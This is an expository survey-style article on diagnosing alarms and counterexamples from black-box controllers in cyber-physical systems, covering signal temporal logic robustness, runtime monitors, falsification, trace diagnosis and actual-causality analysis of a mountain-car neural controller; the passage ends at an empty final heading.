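# Explaining alarms and counterexamples from black-box controllers, and how this differs from verifying the controllers

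## What are a black-box controller, a requirement, an alarm and a counterexample?

Explaining the failures of black-box controllers is part of research on cyber-physical systems, such as cars, aircraft and robots, in which software and physical parts interact over time. A controller reads measurements and chooses the next action. Engineers increasingly train controllers from data, often as neural networks, and the result is a black box. They can observe its inputs and outputs but cannot usefully read what happens in between. When a system with such a controller breaks a safety requirement or sets off an alarm, explanation methods look for what made that run go wrong, and some infer a general rule from several bad runs. Formal verification instead aims to prove mathematically that every run allowed by a stated model will meet the requirement.

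*From Verification to Causality-based Explications* (Baier, Funke and colleagues, 2021) distinguishes verifying a system from explaining it. Model checking automatically and exhaustively compares a model of the system with a requirement. Engineers learn from it whether the requirement holds, but they usually gain little understanding of why.

### The control loop

The controller works in a loop with the plant, the physical system it controls. At each step, the controller receives measurements from the plant and sends back an action, and the plant moves to a new state. The environment, such as wind or other traffic, affects this loop from outside. Most safety requirements concern the whole loop. *A Survey of Algorithms for Black-Box Safety Validation of Cyber-Physical Systems* (Corso, Moss and colleagues, 2020) gives the example that a test vehicle shall not collide with pedestrians. Nobody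 can check this requirement by examining the controller alone, because it also depends on where the pedestrians go.

A trace is the time-stamped record of the states, inputs and actions in one run. Engineers choose which signals to record, and later analysis can use only those. Comparing time stamps also requires a common clock. Each drone in a fleet has its own clock, and Koll and Abbas (2026) point out in *Runtime Monitoring of Distributed Cyber-Physical Systems Without a Global Clock* that two values with the same local time stamp may not have occurred at the same time.

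A toy problem called the mountain car has all of these parts and fits into three lines. A car sits in a valley and has to reach the top of the hill on its right, but its engine is too weak to drive straight up. The problem goes back to Andrew Moore's doctoral thesis of 1990. Lu, Ruchkin and colleagues (2023), in *Causal Repair of Learning-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems*, use these equations for it:

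pos(t+1) = pos(t) + vel(t)

vel(t+1) = vel(t) + 0.0015 · ctrl(t) − 0.0025 · cos(3 · pos(t))

ctrl(t) = f(pos(t), vel(t))

The first two lines describe the plant and the third describes the controller, a function f from position and velocity to thrust. Thrust ranges from −1 (full left) to 1 (full right), position from −1.2 to 0.6, and velocity from −0.07 to 0.07. Lu and colleagues used a small pre-trained neural network for f and treated its internals as invisible.

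Suppose the car stands still at position −0.5 and the controller applies full thrust to the right. The cosine of −1.5 (in radians) is about 0.0707, so the new velocity is 0 + 0.0015 − 0.0025 × 0.0707, or about 0.0013. The position stays at −0.5 because its update uses the old velocity, which is 0. The official version of the benchmark, Gymnasium's *Mountain Car Continuous*, uses the new velocity instead, which puts the car at about −0.4987 after the same step. The difference is tiny, but the two versions are different models, so a result about one does not automatically hold for the other.

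The cosine term represents the pull of the slope. At position 0 it reduces the velocity by 0.0025 at every step, while full thrust adds only 0.0015, so between roughly −0.31 and 0.31 a car on its way up loses speed whatever the controller does. The car must first back up the left slope and roll down to enter this stretch fast enough.

### The requirement and its robustness

Lu and colleagues require the car to reach position 0.45 before step 110. To make such a sentence precise enough for a computer, researchers commonly write it in signal temporal logic (STL), a language for requirements on real-valued signals over time. It comes from Maler and Nickovic (2004), in *Monitoring Temporal Properties of Continuous Signals*. The smallest STL formulas compare some function of the signals with zero, as in pos(t) − 0.45 ≥ 0. Larger formulas combine these with "not", "and" and "until". Two operators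 derived from "until" do most of the work in practice: F ("eventually") requires a condition to hold at some moment in a time window, and G ("always") requires it to hold at every moment in the window. The mountain car's requirement is

φ = F<sub>t<110</sub> (pos(t) ≥ 0.45).

Because this formula has a deadline, a recording of steps 0 to 109 is enough to decide whether a run satisfies it. Corso and colleagues distinguish safety properties, which require that a bad event never happens, from liveness properties, which require that a good event eventually happens. One concrete run can refute a safety property, but no finite record can refute a liveness property, since the good event may still happen later. Without the deadline, the requirement would be "the car eventually reaches 0.45", which is a liveness property.

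A verdict of true or false does not separate a near miss from a hopeless run. Fainekos and Pappas, in *Robustness of Temporal Logic Specifications for Continuous-Time Signals*, and later Donzé and Maler (2010), in *Robust Satisfaction of Temporal Logic over Real-Valued Signals*, replaced the verdict with a number, the robustness of the trace. It is positive if the trace meets the requirement and negative if the trace violates it, and its size is the margin. The rules for computing it follow the structure of the formula:

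- for a comparison h ≥ 0, the robustness is the value of h;
- "not" flips the sign;
- "and" takes the smaller of two values;
- "eventually" takes the largest value in the window;
- "always" takes the smallest value in the window.

For the mountain car, robustness is the highest position in steps 0 to 109, minus 0.45. In one invented run, the car rocks back and forth, reaches 0.21 at step 88 and rolls down again. Its robustness is 0.21 − 0.45 = −0.24, so the run violates the requirement. If the same car went on to reach 0.50 at step 118, the value would still be −0.24, because step 118 lies outside the window. In a second invented run, the car crosses the 0.45 line at step 96, reaching 0.47, and stops there. Its robustness is 0.47 − 0.45 = +0.02, so the run passes.

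The car had 13 steps to spare even though its robustness was only +0.02, because this measure captures only distance in position. A separate notion, temporal robustness, covers tolerance to delay, as the survey *Temporal logics and formal synthesis for robot planning and control* (2026) explains. *Privacy-Preserving Robust Monitoring of Dense-Time Temporal Logic* (2026) classes a robustness of zero as inconclusive. If a formula has robustness zero, so does its negation, and the sign therefore doesn't show which of them holds.

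### Monitors and alarms

A monitor is a program that reads a run and gives a verdict once it has enough information. Bartocci, Falcone and colleagues, in *Introduction to Runtime Verification*, distinguish offline monitoring, which checks a stored trace after the run is over, from online monitoring, which checks the trace while the system is running. Online monitors work with unfinished traces, so many of them have a third verdict, "undecided", in addition to "met" and "violated". They don't always have to wait for the deadline. If the mountain car is at −0.5 at step 100, with nine steps left and at most 0.07 covered in each, it can get no further than 0.13. Every possible continuation fails, so the monitor can report the violation at once.

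An alarm is the monitor's signal. It may mean that the system has broken a requirement, is about to break one, or is only behaving abnormally, and an explanation has to start from the correct meaning. *Anytime-Valid Runtime Monitoring of Learned Barrier Certificates* (Cao, Wu and colleagues, 2026) presents a monitor for which these meanings are easy to confuse. A barrier certificate is a function B that assigns every state a non-negative score. The score must be at least 1 outside the safe region, and on average it must not rise from one step to the next. If both conditions hold, a run that starts in state x stays safe with probability at least 1 − B(x). But when engineers learn B from data, the condition on the average may fail once the machine is in service.

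The monitor of Cao and colleagues tests that condition during the run. It starts with an evidence score of 1. At each step it multiplies the score by 1 + λδ, where δ is the change in B over that step and λ is a non-negative stake that the monitor sets before the step, using only past data. A steady rise in B makes the score grow, and the alarm goes off when the score reaches 1/α, which is 20 for α = 0.05. If the certificate is sound, the chance that the alarm ever goes off during the run is at most α. The alarm is statistical evidence against the certificate, and Cao and colleagues warn against reading it as a prediction that the machine will enter an unsafe state. Explaining such an alarm means explaining why B kept rising, which can happen without a crash.

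### Counterexamples and falsification

A counterexample is a run that violates the requirement, or the input that produces it. Falsification is the search for one, usually by simulation. Robustness turns the search into a minimisation problem. The search algorithm picks an input, simulates the run, computes its robustness, and uses the result to choose the next input. It succeeds when the robustness drops below zero.

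*Large Language Models as Falsifiers for Cyber-Physical Systems* (Arjomandbigdeli, Zhou and Bak, 2026) illustrates this with a simulated automatic-transmission car whose speed must not exceed 120 during the first 20 seconds. Each input consists of seven throttle settings and three brake settings, spread over 50 seconds. With the brake off and full throttle for the first three settings and none afterwards, the speed peaks at about 119.6 in the first 20 seconds and the robustness is +0.42. The car exceeds 120 shortly afterwards, which the requirement permits. With full throttle throughout, the speed reaches 120.2 at second 20 and the robustness is −0.21, so this input is a counterexample.

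Most falsification tools choose the next input with numerical optimisers, which use only the scores. Arjomandbigdeli and colleagues used a language model instead, and gave it the recorded outputs and the names of the signals as well as the scores. Their tool needed fewer simulations on average than the established ones on 14 of 21 benchmark requirements. On six, it typically found a counterexample in the first simulation. Before that simulation an optimiser has no scores to use, but a language model can guess from the word "throttle" how to make a car go too fast.

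Simulations can be slow, so some tools instead search a surrogate, a simpler model trained to imitate the system. In *Data-Driven Falsification of Cyber-Physical Systems*, Kundu, Gon and Ray (2025) train a neural network or a decision tree on recorded runs. When the search on the neural network finds a violation, their tool runs the same input on the actual system. If the system does not reproduce the violation, the counterexample was spurious, and the tool excludes it and searches again. If a search runs out of time without finding a violation, one may still exist.

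### What the analyst has access to

An analyst who has only recorded traces can compute their robustness, run a monitor over them and compare good runs with bad ones. With a simulator, the analyst can also change something and run the system again. *Bayesian Safety Validation for Failure Probability Estimation of Black-Box Systems* (2023) defines black-box work by this kind of access, in which the analyst can only pass inputs to the system and observe its outputs. Lu and colleagues also assume that their simulator is exact and deterministic, and that they can replace the controller f with any other function and see whether the car then arrives in time.

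Access to the controller's internals, such as the weights of a neural network, allows white-box methods, including many proofs. But having the weights is not always enough. Corso and colleagues also count a system as a black box when its model is too complex to reason about explicitly, and in 2020 they included large neural networks, with millions or billions of parameters. Knowing the plant is separate from knowing the controller. In the mountain car, the plant is two readable lines of arithmetic, and only f is opaque.

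### Three claims about failure

After a run of the mountain car fails, an engineer might claim that this run failed because of X, that runs of kind R fail, or that no permitted run fails. These three claims cover different sets of runs. Here φ is the requirement, and P is the set of permitted runs, which are all runs from the starting states, inputs and disturbances that φ is meant to cover.

"This run failed because of X" concerns a single run r that has already happened. X might be the thrust that the controller chose in certain states. In its simplest form the claim is that

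r violates φ, and there is another value x′ for X such that r with X changed to x′ meets φ,

where everything downstream of X follows the system's own equations after the change, and no smaller part of X would have been enough. Philosophers call this actual or token-level causation, and *Counterfactual Causality for Reachability and Safety based on Distance Functions* (2023) describes it as the natural view for explaining counterexamples, since it looks back from an event that took place. The claim involves no run except r and its altered versions.

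"Runs of kind R fail" is a failure rule, for instance "the car fails whenever it starts to the right of −0.45". It covers runs that nobody has recorded:

for every run r in P, if r is of kind R, then r violates φ.

Some rules are weaker, stating only that most runs of kind R fail, or that they fail with at least some given probability. A rule does not show that R causes failure, since R may be a reliable sign of failure without causing it. It also doesn't cover runs outside R, so the converse claim, that all failures are of kind R, needs separate support.

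"No permitted run fails" is the claim that formal verification tries to prove:

for every run r in P, r meets φ.

Its content depends on P. Lu and colleagues fix one starting state, (−0.5, 0), and their system is deterministic, so P has exactly one member and one simulation is enough to check it. Their network failed that simulation. Gymnasium starts the car at a random position between −0.6 and −0.4. If P covers that whole interval, it is infinite, and no finite number of simulations can check every member.

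One counterexample in P refutes the claim that no permitted run fails, even if nobody finds out why the run failed or which other runs resemble it. Refuting a strict failure rule instead requires a permitted run of kind R that passes. If P contains no runs of kind R, the rule is vacuously true, so it can hold even when the controller has been proved never to fail.

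## What triggered the alarm, and which part of the trace and requirement does it point to?

The meaning of an alarm depends on the condition that engineers have programmed into the monitor.

### What an alarm asserts

The most direct trigger for an alarm is a violation of the requirement itself. If the signals are accurate and the monitor has no bugs, an alarm from a requirement monitor means that the run violates the formula or that every possible continuation of the run will.

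Reading the verdict too early removes that certainty. *Formal, Executable and Explainable Runtime Monitoring of Spoken Air Traffic Control* (2026) presents a monitor for spoken procedures, with rules that require a response within a set number of seconds. Until someone responds, the rule evaluates to false, although the response may still arrive before the deadline. A program that reported this value as an alarm would raise many false alarms.

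Some monitors give an uncertain verdict rather than none. *Runtime Verification for LTL in Stochastic Systems* (2025) describes a monitor for systems that behave randomly with unknown probabilities. The monitor estimates which probabilistic model would most likely have produced the trace so far and bases its verdict on how likely the requirement is to hold under that model, so the verdict's reliability depends on how accurate the estimated model is.

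A monitor's silence is weaker evidence than an alarm. *On the monitorability of linear-time timed logics* (2026) gives a timed requirement with infinitely many violating runs on which no monitor can ever reach a verdict. Even years without an alarm would not show that a system meets such a requirement.

An anomaly detector does not check a requirement. *Attributions for ML-based ICS Anomaly Detection* (Fung, Zeng and Bauer, 2024) describes the common design for industrial control systems such as water treatment plants. Engineers train a model on recordings of normal operation to predict the next reading of every sensor and actuator from earlier readings. The alarm goes off when the total prediction error exceeds a threshold, so it shows only that the plant has departed from the model's predictions. The cause may be an attack, a worn valve or a legitimate way of running the plant that was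 missing from the recordings, and none of these necessarily breaks a safety requirement.

### Alarms about a safety certificate

An alarm from Cao and colleagues' monitor is evidence that a barrier certificate is unsound. The certificate is a score that bounds the chance of leaving the safe region. An alarm is false only if the certificate is sound, so an alarm can be correct even when the run ends safely.

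Cao and colleagues measured alarm rates by simulating 1,000 runs of up to 400 steps from each of 1,000 starting states, with the permitted false-alarm rate set to 5%. Two of their systems had certificates they could prove sound. In the first, the alarm went off in 0.9% of runs from the worst starting state. In the second, it never went off.

They then disturbed the second system with a random push from step 100 onwards, which made its certificate unsound. At one state, for example, the score is 0.1986 but rises to an average of 0.2032 after the next step. With the push, the alarm rate exceeded 5% for 82% of the starting states. A third system had a neural controller and a neural certificate, both trained on samples. Its certificate was unsound from the start, and the alarm rate exceeded 5% for 79% of the starting states.

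Cao and colleagues also tested what happens if the alarm triggers an emergency stop. They used a simulated robot arm in addition to the two simulated systems with unsound certificates. The arm was controlled by a vision-language-action policy, a neural network that turns camera images and a written instruction into motion commands. They injected six faults into the arm, such as rotating every command by 180° or pushing the hand with a constant force, and recorded 180 faulty runs.

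| System | Runs with an alarm | Unsafe runs without the stop | Unsafe runs with the stop |
|---|---|---|---|
| Second system with the push | 47.3% | 0% | 0% |
| Third system | 46.7% | 42.9% | 22.7% |
| Robot arm with faults | 76.1% | 46.1% | 10.6% |

In the second system, nearly half of the runs set off the alarm, and none left the safe region. The alarms correctly indicated that the certificate was unsound, but an operator who took them for warnings of a crash would have stopped hundreds of thousands of harmless runs. When Cao and colleagues retrained the certificate and changed nothing else, the alarms disappeared.

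On the robot arm, the stop reduced the number of runs that left the workspace from 83 to 19, and 30 runs without a fault produced no alarm. This result depended on a threshold that starts low and rises during the run, which catches trouble earlier but raises the guaranteed ceiling on false alarms from 10% to about 27%. With the constant threshold, 40 runs became unsafe despite the stop. In several runs, the arm left the workspace within 35 to 39 steps, before enough evidence had built up for either threshold. The stop did not help the arm complete its task. The arm completed 12 of the 180 faulty runs without the stop and 10 with it.

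### Where the fault may lie

The fault behind an alarm can lie in any part of the loop, or in the monitoring itself:

- The controller may contain the defect. In a lane-change simulation by Caldas, Araujo and colleagues (2024), in *Search-based Trace Diagnostic for Cyber-Physical Systems*, the controller set a flag after evading another car and never reset it.
- The plant may have changed. Cao and colleagues left the robot's policy alone and altered how the arm carried out its commands.
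- A sensor may report wrong values. Bartocci, Manjunath and colleagues (2019), in *Automatic Failure Explanation in CPS Models*, simulated an aircraft in which two position sensors fail one after the other.
- The monitor may rest on a wrong assumption, like the certificate that the random push made unsound.
- The requirement may not express what its writer meant.

Faulty requirements are not rare. *Causality and Responsibility for Formal Verification and Beyond* (Chockler, 2016) reports that hardware engineers at IBM typically saw 20% of requirements pass "vacuously" in the first verification runs of a new design, meaning that part of the formula had no effect on the result. These passes always pointed to a real problem in the design, the requirement or the assumptions about the environment. A test can also fail because its input lay outside the conditions the system was designed for.

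The alarm alone does not show which of these cases occurred. Trace diagnosis narrows the search by finding the parts of the trace and requirement that produce the verdict.

### Which recorded values produce the verdict?

Suppose a car is required to have both its brakes and its brake lights on whenever the vehicle ahead is closer than 7 metres. At second 12 of a run, the gap is 6 metres and both are off. The requirement holds at every other moment.

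Beer, Ben-David, Chockler and colleagues developed a method that marks the values responsible for such a failure. They treat each signal value at each time step as a variable that could have been different. A value counts as a cause if changing it would turn the failure into a pass, possibly after some other changes that do not remove the failure by themselves. (This adapts a formal definition of actual cause by Halpern and Pearl.) In the example:

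- If the gap at second 12 had not been below 7 metres, the requirement would have held. The gap is a cause.
- If only the brakes had been on, the requirement would still have failed because of the lights. But once the lights are on, the brakes decide the verdict. The brakes are a cause.
- By the same reasoning, the lights are a cause.

The method would therefore mark three values at second 12 and none elsewhere. In IBM's verification platform RuleBase, engineers see the marks as red dots on a diagram of the signals. Chockler explains that the method needs only the trace and the formula, so its running time does not depend on the size of the system. Because an exact computation would be too slow for interactive use, the tool computes an approximation in a single pass over the trace. She reports that the approximation is correct on all but contrived examples.

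Chockler and Halpern also defined a degree of responsibility, 1/(k + 1), where k is the smallest number of other changes needed before the value becomes decisive. The gap needs no other changes and scores 1, while the brakes and the lights need one each and score 1/2. An engineer would probably care more about the brakes than the gap, but the score measures only influence on the formula. Chockler notes that applications in formal verification typically contain no equations linking the variables. Switching on the brakes at second 12 therefore leaves the gap at second 13 as recorded, although in a real car the gap would have grown.

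According to Bartocci and colleagues, *Trace Diagnostics Using Temporal Implicants* (Ferrère, Maler and Nickovic, 2015) instead identifies small segments of the trace that are sufficient to imply the violation. In the example, the gap and brake values at second 12 are enough to make the requirement fail whatever the lights do, so a minimal explanation can leave the lights out.

How far this narrows the search depends on the formula. If a car's speed must always stay below 120, a single reading above 120 is enough to prove a violation. The mountain car has to reach position 0.45 before step 110, and only all 110 positions together prove that it never did, so the minimal segment is the whole position recording. Marking causes would also select all 110 positions, because raising any one of them to 0.45 would have produced a pass.

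A monitor can also output a proof of its verdict. For the braking example, the proof would run as follows. The gap at second 12 is 6, so "closer than 7" is true. The brakes are off, so "brakes and lights on" is false. A true condition with a false consequence makes the rule false at second 12, so the rule does not always hold. A second, much simpler program can check each of these steps without relying on the monitor. *Explainable Online Monitoring of Metric Temporal Logic* (Lima, Herasimau, Traytel and colleagues, 2023) presents a monitor of this type for metric temporal logic, a close relative of STL. The air traffic monitor does something similar on a smaller scale by linking each violation it reports to the observed facts behind it. A checked proof rules out mistakes in the monitor's reasoning, but not in its input data. If the distance sensor was wrong about the 6 metres, the proof is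 still valid, but its conclusion about the road may be false.

### Changing the requirement to locate the failure

Violations of long requirements with several thresholds and time limits are harder to diagnose by reading values off the trace. Caldas and colleagues keep the trace fixed and change the requirement to find which changes would have let the run pass.

Their main example is the lane-change simulation. The controlled car keeps its lane while another car cuts in. Let y be the other car's lateral position, a the gap between the cars along the road and b the gap sideways, all in metres. The requirement is

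G ( (0.5 < y < 3.5 and a < 2.0 and b < 1.5) → F<sub>≤1 s</sub> (b > 1.0) ).

Put in words, whenever the other car is in the central part of the lane and close by, the sideways gap must exceed 1 metre within one second. In a scenario where the other car tries to change lanes twice, the run violates this requirement. The diagnosis then takes four steps:

1. The engineer selects the parts of the requirement that may change. Here these are the start and the end of the period that G covers, the limit of 3.5, the "and" before the condition on b, and the final 1.0.
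2. An evolutionary algorithm produces variants of the requirement by changing and recombining these parts. It favours variants that stay close to the original.
3. A checker evaluates every variant on the same recorded trace. The original fails, but the variant with 2.8006 in place of 3.5 passes.
4. A learning algorithm fits a decision tree to the verdicts. Each branching point tests one of the changed parts, and each leaf predicts pass or fail. The search continues until the tree is stable.

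In the resulting tree, the requirement passes if the period it covers ends by about 4.7 seconds. If the period extends beyond about 5.2 seconds and the "and" is kept, the requirement passes only if the limit is lowered from 3.5 to about 2.8. The violation therefore happens late in the run, while the other car is more than 2.8 metres across. The other car's second attempt to change lanes begins at 4.5 seconds, so the controlled car must have responded to the first attempt but not the second. Two requirements about braking held on the same trace, which suggested that the brakes were not the cause.

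With these clues, Caldas and colleagues examined the controller's rule for evasive moves and found the flag. The controller set the flag after completing an evasion and did not reset it when the other car came back. After they added the reset, the simulation met all four requirements in all four scenarios.

Caldas and colleagues warn against reading 2.8006 as a proposal for a better limit. Writing it into the requirement would have stopped the alarm without fixing the defect. The tree can contain only terms from the requirement, so the flag does not appear in it. Finding the flag took a person who could read the controller's logic, and a neural network controller would have had no such flag to find.

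In the 2026 version of their study, Caldas and colleagues tested the method on 17 violated requirements. Sixteen came from a testing competition and concerned either an automatic transmission or a line of cars following each other. The other came from a mobile robot. For each requirement, they selected the changeable parts in two ways, which made 34 experiments, and they repeated each experiment ten times. An expert drew up a reference tree for each experiment without seeing the tool's output. The tool produced a usable diagnosis that matched the expert's in 29 of the 34 experiments. In those 29, an average of 98.8% of the variants that the tool's tree classed as passing were also passing in the expert's tree. The tool's tree found an average of 97.4% of the variants that the expert's tree classed as passing, and 69.3% in the worst case.

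The five failures had two causes. In two experiments on the same requirement, only words such as "always", "eventually" and "and" could change, which gave between two and eight distinct verdicts, too few to learn a tree from. The other three reached the five-day time limit in all ten repetitions. Some of the 29 successful experiments were also unreliable, and one succeeded in only four of ten repetitions.

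Checking the variants took up nearly all of the running time. When Caldas and colleagues replaced their checker with an STL monitor, diagnosing one of the slow requirements took about six minutes instead of more than four days. However, STL is a less expressive language for requirements.

The agreement with the expert is limited evidence, because the expert was a co-author and the comparison concerned which variants of the requirement the trace would pass. It did not test whether the diagnosis led to a defect. For simple requirements, the diagnosis also adds little to what was already known. For example, with the transmission's speed limit of 120, the tool found that the requirement begins to pass at 120.006, and the expert put the boundary at 120.023. This boundary is the highest speed in the run, and the robustness value already gives its distance from the limit.

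The tree also depends on which parts of the requirement are allowed to change. Another requirement in the lane-change simulation forbids braking harder than 3 m/s² unless a collision is less than 1.5 seconds away. When both numbers could change, the tree branched first on the time to collision, at about 2.0 seconds. When Caldas and colleagues held that number fixed, the tree branched on the deceleration, at about 3.5 m/s². Both trees correctly describe the same failure, in which the car braked at up to 3.5 m/s² with about 2 seconds to spare. An engineer may see this as braking too hard or braking too early, depending on which number she allowed to vary. In other experiments, the tool learned no tree when the changeable parts left out an important one.

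### Using signals inside the model

The methods described so far use only the signals that the requirement mentions. Bartocci and colleagues built CPSDebug for engineers who can also record what happens inside the system. It works on models in Simulink, a widely used tool for designing control systems, and compares the system's internal behavior in a failing run with that in passing runs.

Bartocci and colleagues use the example of a control system for aircraft elevators, the surfaces that pitch the nose up or down. The model has 426 signals, 361 of them internal. It also has spare sensors and actuators, so a single fault does no visible harm. They made one position sensor on the left side fail at second 2 and the other at second 4, after which the elevator stopped following the pilot's commands.

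CPSDebug first records all internal signals in about 150 passing runs and discards signals that nearly duplicate others, which leaves 121 signals. It then infers properties that held throughout the passing runs and checks the failing run against them. One of the 96 properties was that the failure indicators of the two left sensors always have the same value. The failing run violated 17 properties, and the first violations clustered around seconds 2 and 4. For each cluster, CPSDebug produces a snapshot of the model with the suspicious blocks highlighted. The first snapshot led to the sensor that failed at second 2.

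The main advantage of internal signals is that they let the diagnosis go back this far. The elevator's position alone would not have been enough, because the spare sensor hid the first fault for two seconds. However, the inferred properties describe what happened to be true in the passing runs, so violating one is only a hint. CPSDebug assumes that the earliest violations are closest to the source.

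In the first evaluation, CPSDebug identified the source of three out of four injected faults. It missed an incorrect gear-change condition in an automatic transmission because that fault altered only the timing of the gear changes, which the inferred properties did not cover. Bartocci, Manjunath and colleagues (2021), in *CPSDebug*, added a second learning method that infers how long the system normally stays in each state, and the tool then found all four. The addition also made the tool less precise, as it unnecessarily flagged 15 more variables in each of the two aircraft cases. The tool's developers injected all four faults, in only two models, so the results are weak evidence of how well it would find faults that were not planted.

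Three engineers from industry were also shown the output of the 2019 version. One found it potentially very useful and two found it somewhat useful, but two of the three could not clearly tell from it what had caused what.

CPSDebug depends on internal signals that engineers can interpret. If it flags a sensor's failure indicator as suspicious, an engineer knows where to look next. She could record a neural network's activations in the same way, but a break in the usual relationship between two neurons with no known meaning would give her little to act on.

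### Do attribution scores find the manipulated sensor?

An anomaly alarm covers the whole plant, and the operator has to decide which component to inspect first. Attribution methods are meant to help by scoring how much each input of a model influences its output, here the prediction error that set off the alarm. LIME and SHAP, two of the best known, alter the inputs slightly, observe how the output changes and fit a simple model to the results. Other methods use the gradients of the detector's network. The simplest approach is to rank the components by their prediction errors, which requires no attribution method.

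Early tests of this simple ranking were encouraging but small. Kravchik and Shabtai traced eight of ten attacks on a water treatment testbed to the right component by looking at the few largest errors. But Fung and colleagues point out that the dataset contains 32 attacks, and that nobody had evaluated the rest. Hwang and Lee used only two attacks.

Fung and colleagues repeated the test on a larger scale, with five detectors, eight attribution methods and 156 manipulations of sensors and actuators. Of these, 67 took place in real water systems in Singapore, where the operators had labelled which component they manipulated and when. The rest came from a simulated chemical plant. Ranking by prediction error performed poorly. The attribution methods did better, but only when they analysed data from the start of the manipulation.

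In practice, the detectors often raised the alarm either immediately or long after the attack began, and the scores were inaccurate at both points. One likely reason for the inaccuracy with late alarms is that the effects of a manipulation spread. If an attacker makes a full tank look empty, the controller pumps in more water, and soon the readings of pumps, valves and other tanks differ from the predictions too. The component with the largest error may then be one that only reacted to the manipulation. The methods had the most difficulty with small manipulations and with actuators with only a few discrete settings, such as open and closed. Combining the scores of several methods worked better than using any single method.

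*Enhancing Network Security Management in Water Systems using FM-based Attack Attribution* (2025) addresses effects that spread from one component to another. It argues that LIME, SHAP and similar methods focus on the importance of individual inputs and miss the interactions between sensors and actuators. It proposes using factorization machines instead, which are models with explicit terms for pairs of inputs. Given an anomaly in a pump, this method can suggest other components as possible root causes.

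Even a perfect attribution would explain only the detector, which is a separate model from the controller. In the tank example, the controller responded to the reading as its designers intended, but the reading was wrong.

### The verdict and the controller's choice

Diagnosing a trace against a requirement leaves the same gap, because it explains why the formula is false on the recording, not necessarily why the controller acted as it did. For the mountain car, a diagnosis of the failed run consists of 110 positions below 0.45. These positions fully explain the verdict, but they don't show what the network did wrong. It may have pushed right too early, before the car had climbed far enough up the left slope, or eased off during the final ascent. Either mistake can keep every recorded position too low. Telling them apart requires changing the thrust at particular steps and running the car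 again.

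## Which of the controller's decisions caused the violation?

An engineer can use the but-for test to check whether a decision caused the violation. The engineer changes the decision, uses the plant's equations to compute the rest of the run, and compares the new verdict with the original. For example, if the mountain car reaches the goal in time after the engineer changes the suspected thrusts, the violation would not have happened but for those thrusts.

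After the change, the car moves through states that it never reached in the original run, so the engineer must either replay the recorded later thrusts or let the controller respond to the new measurements. These choices can give different answers, because an early push to the left may save the run only if the controller then uses the extra speed.

Running the system again guards against mistaking a coincidence for a cause. Lu and colleagues give the example of a student who always wears a green jacket and fails several exams. Every failure in the records coincides with the jacket, but taking it off would not help the student pass.

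### When two decisions are each enough

Suppose a tank has room for 5 more litres, and its controller opens two valves that each let in 6. The tank overflows. If the controller had kept the first valve closed, the second would still have made the tank overflow, so opening the first valve fails the but-for test. Opening the second fails for the same reason, so by this test, neither decision caused the overflow. *Explaining Failures of Cyber-Physical Systems with Actual Causality* (Elimelech, Yaacov and colleagues, 2026) illustrates the same problem with two arsonists who each drop a lit match in a forest, where one match is enough to start the fire.

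Halpern and Pearl's definition of an actual cause, which also underlies the red dots in IBM's RuleBase, handles such cases. Let X be the suspected variables, x their actual values and φ the outcome, here the violation. The notation [X ← x′] φ means that φ would hold if someone set X to x′ and everything downstream followed its equations. In the version that Lu and colleagues use, X = x is an actual cause of φ if it meets four conditions:

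- AC1: X = x and φ both happened.
- AC2(a): [X ← x′, W ← w] ¬φ holds for some alternative values x′ and some setting w of a set W of other variables. In words, changing the suspects avoids the violation, if necessary together with changes elsewhere.
- AC2(b): [X ← x, W ← w, Z′ ← z\*] φ holds for every set Z′ of remaining variables, held at their actual values z\*. In words, the changes elsewhere do not avoid the violation by themselves.
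- AC3: No smaller part of X meets AC1 and AC2.

To test whether opening the first valve is a cause, let W be the second valve and w be "closed". If the first valve is closed too, nothing flows in and the tank doesn't overflow, as AC2(a) requires. If the first valve is open, its 6 litres are enough for an overflow, as AC2(b) requires. Opening the first valve is therefore an actual cause, and so is opening the second.

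In 2015 Halpern modified the definition to require that the variables in W keep the values they actually had, which made AC2(b) unnecessary. *Computing Actual Causes for Neural Network Predictions under Structured Causal Inputs* (2026) explains that the definition was changed because the older version could count something as a cause solely because of a circumstance that never occurred. In the tank, the second valve was actually open, so under the modified definition neither valve alone is a cause, and the cause is the pair. The change makes little practical difference if each part of a cause is also called a cause, as it is in *Causal Analysis of Failures of Cyber-Physical Systems with Continuous Inputs* (Yaacov, Kelly and colleagues, 2026).

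Holding variables at their actual values helps when one cause keeps another from taking effect. Finkbeiner, Jahn and Siber (2024), in *Counterfactual Explanations for MITL Violations*, recall a classic example in which Suzy and Billy both throw rocks at a bottle. Suzy's rock arrives first and breaks it. If she had not thrown, Billy's rock would have broken the bottle, so her throw fails the but-for test. But Billy's rock did not actually hit the bottle. If the analyst keeps that fact fixed and removes Suzy's throw, the bottle stays whole, so her throw counts as the cause. Holding facts fixed in this way does not make Billy's throw a cause.

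All these conditions concern a single event. "Opening the valves caused this overflow" does not imply that opening them always makes a tank overflow, since an emptier tank would have held the water. A general causal law, such as "smoking causes cancer", is a claim about a type of event. Elimelech and colleagues point out that researchers usually support such laws with statistics from many past cases to predict new cases, which helps little in explaining one rare crash.

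### Searching the mountain car's controller

Lu and colleagues apply the definition to the neural network that failed the mountain car's requirement. Their variables are parts of the controller's behavior. A variable states what thrust the controller gives in a small region of positions and velocities, whenever the car is there. The search has four steps:

1. The program turns the network into a table. It divides position into 18 intervals and velocity into 14, which makes 252 input cells, and divides thrust into 20 bins. Each cell is assigned one bin, and the table outputs the middle of that bin. The program chooses cells fine enough that the table fails the requirement just as the network did.
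2. It fills in the table at random and simulates the result, again and again, until the car reaches the goal in time.
3. It moves the successful table back towards the original, one small change at a time. It keeps a step back only if the car still arrives in time.
4. The cells that still differ at the end are the reported cause, and the new table is the repair.

The random search found three successful tables, and the car also reached the goal with all three tables from step 3. The first of these differed from the original in 153 of the 252 cells. Lu and colleagues conclude that the actual cause of the failure was the network's thrust in those 153 cells. Undoing the changes took 1,231 simulations and about two and a half hours. A binary-search variant took 880 simulations and 83 minutes. Nearly all of this time went into running the simulator.

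This procedure never changes anything outside the suspected cells, so W is empty and AC2(b) holds automatically. It returns a set of cells that jointly pass the but-for test. Allowing sets is enough to solve the tank problem, since closing both valves prevents the overflow.

The reported set covers most of the table, and it cannot be minimal. The controller looks up one cell per step, so a run of 110 steps uses at most 110 cells. At least 43 of the 153 cells are therefore not used in the repaired run. Restoring the original thrust in those cells would not change the run, so a smaller set would have been enough, contrary to AC3.

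This is probably because the program tries to undo each change only once. A change may be necessary at that point but become unnecessary when later steps send the car along a different route that avoids the cell. Lu and colleagues' proof of minimality assumes that the search would have found any smaller set, which a single pass does not guarantee. Repeating the pass until it undoes nothing more would remove the unused cells. Even then, the program might be able to undo two changes together but not separately.

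### What follows if the search fails?

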